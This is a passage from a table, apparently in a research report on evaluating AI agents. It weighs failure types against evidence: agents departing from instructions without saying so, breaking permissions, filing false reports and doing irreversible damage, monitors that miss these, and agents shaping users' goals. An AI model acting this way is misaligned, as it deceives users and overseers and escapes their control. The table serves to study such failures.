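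| Failure to meet a planted requirement | Real users would also reject the result and couldn't easily have corrected it | Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse with shoppers who needed more help | People called 70.6% of τ-bench's failed conversations successful | Survives with conditions |
| Undisclosed departures, broken permissions, false reports and irreversible damage | The rule and the record of actions are clear, whatever the user's full goal | Evaluators can compare actions with instructions, logs and saved copies | People must still judge which choices matter, and monitors miss many of them | Survives |
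| Claims that people stay in control | The system doesn't shape people's wants, and people can discover and undo what it does | Simulated and hired users steered plans toward assigned goals | 45 of 60 people sent a letter that didn't do what they had asked; approval can come from a changed standard | Not shown |
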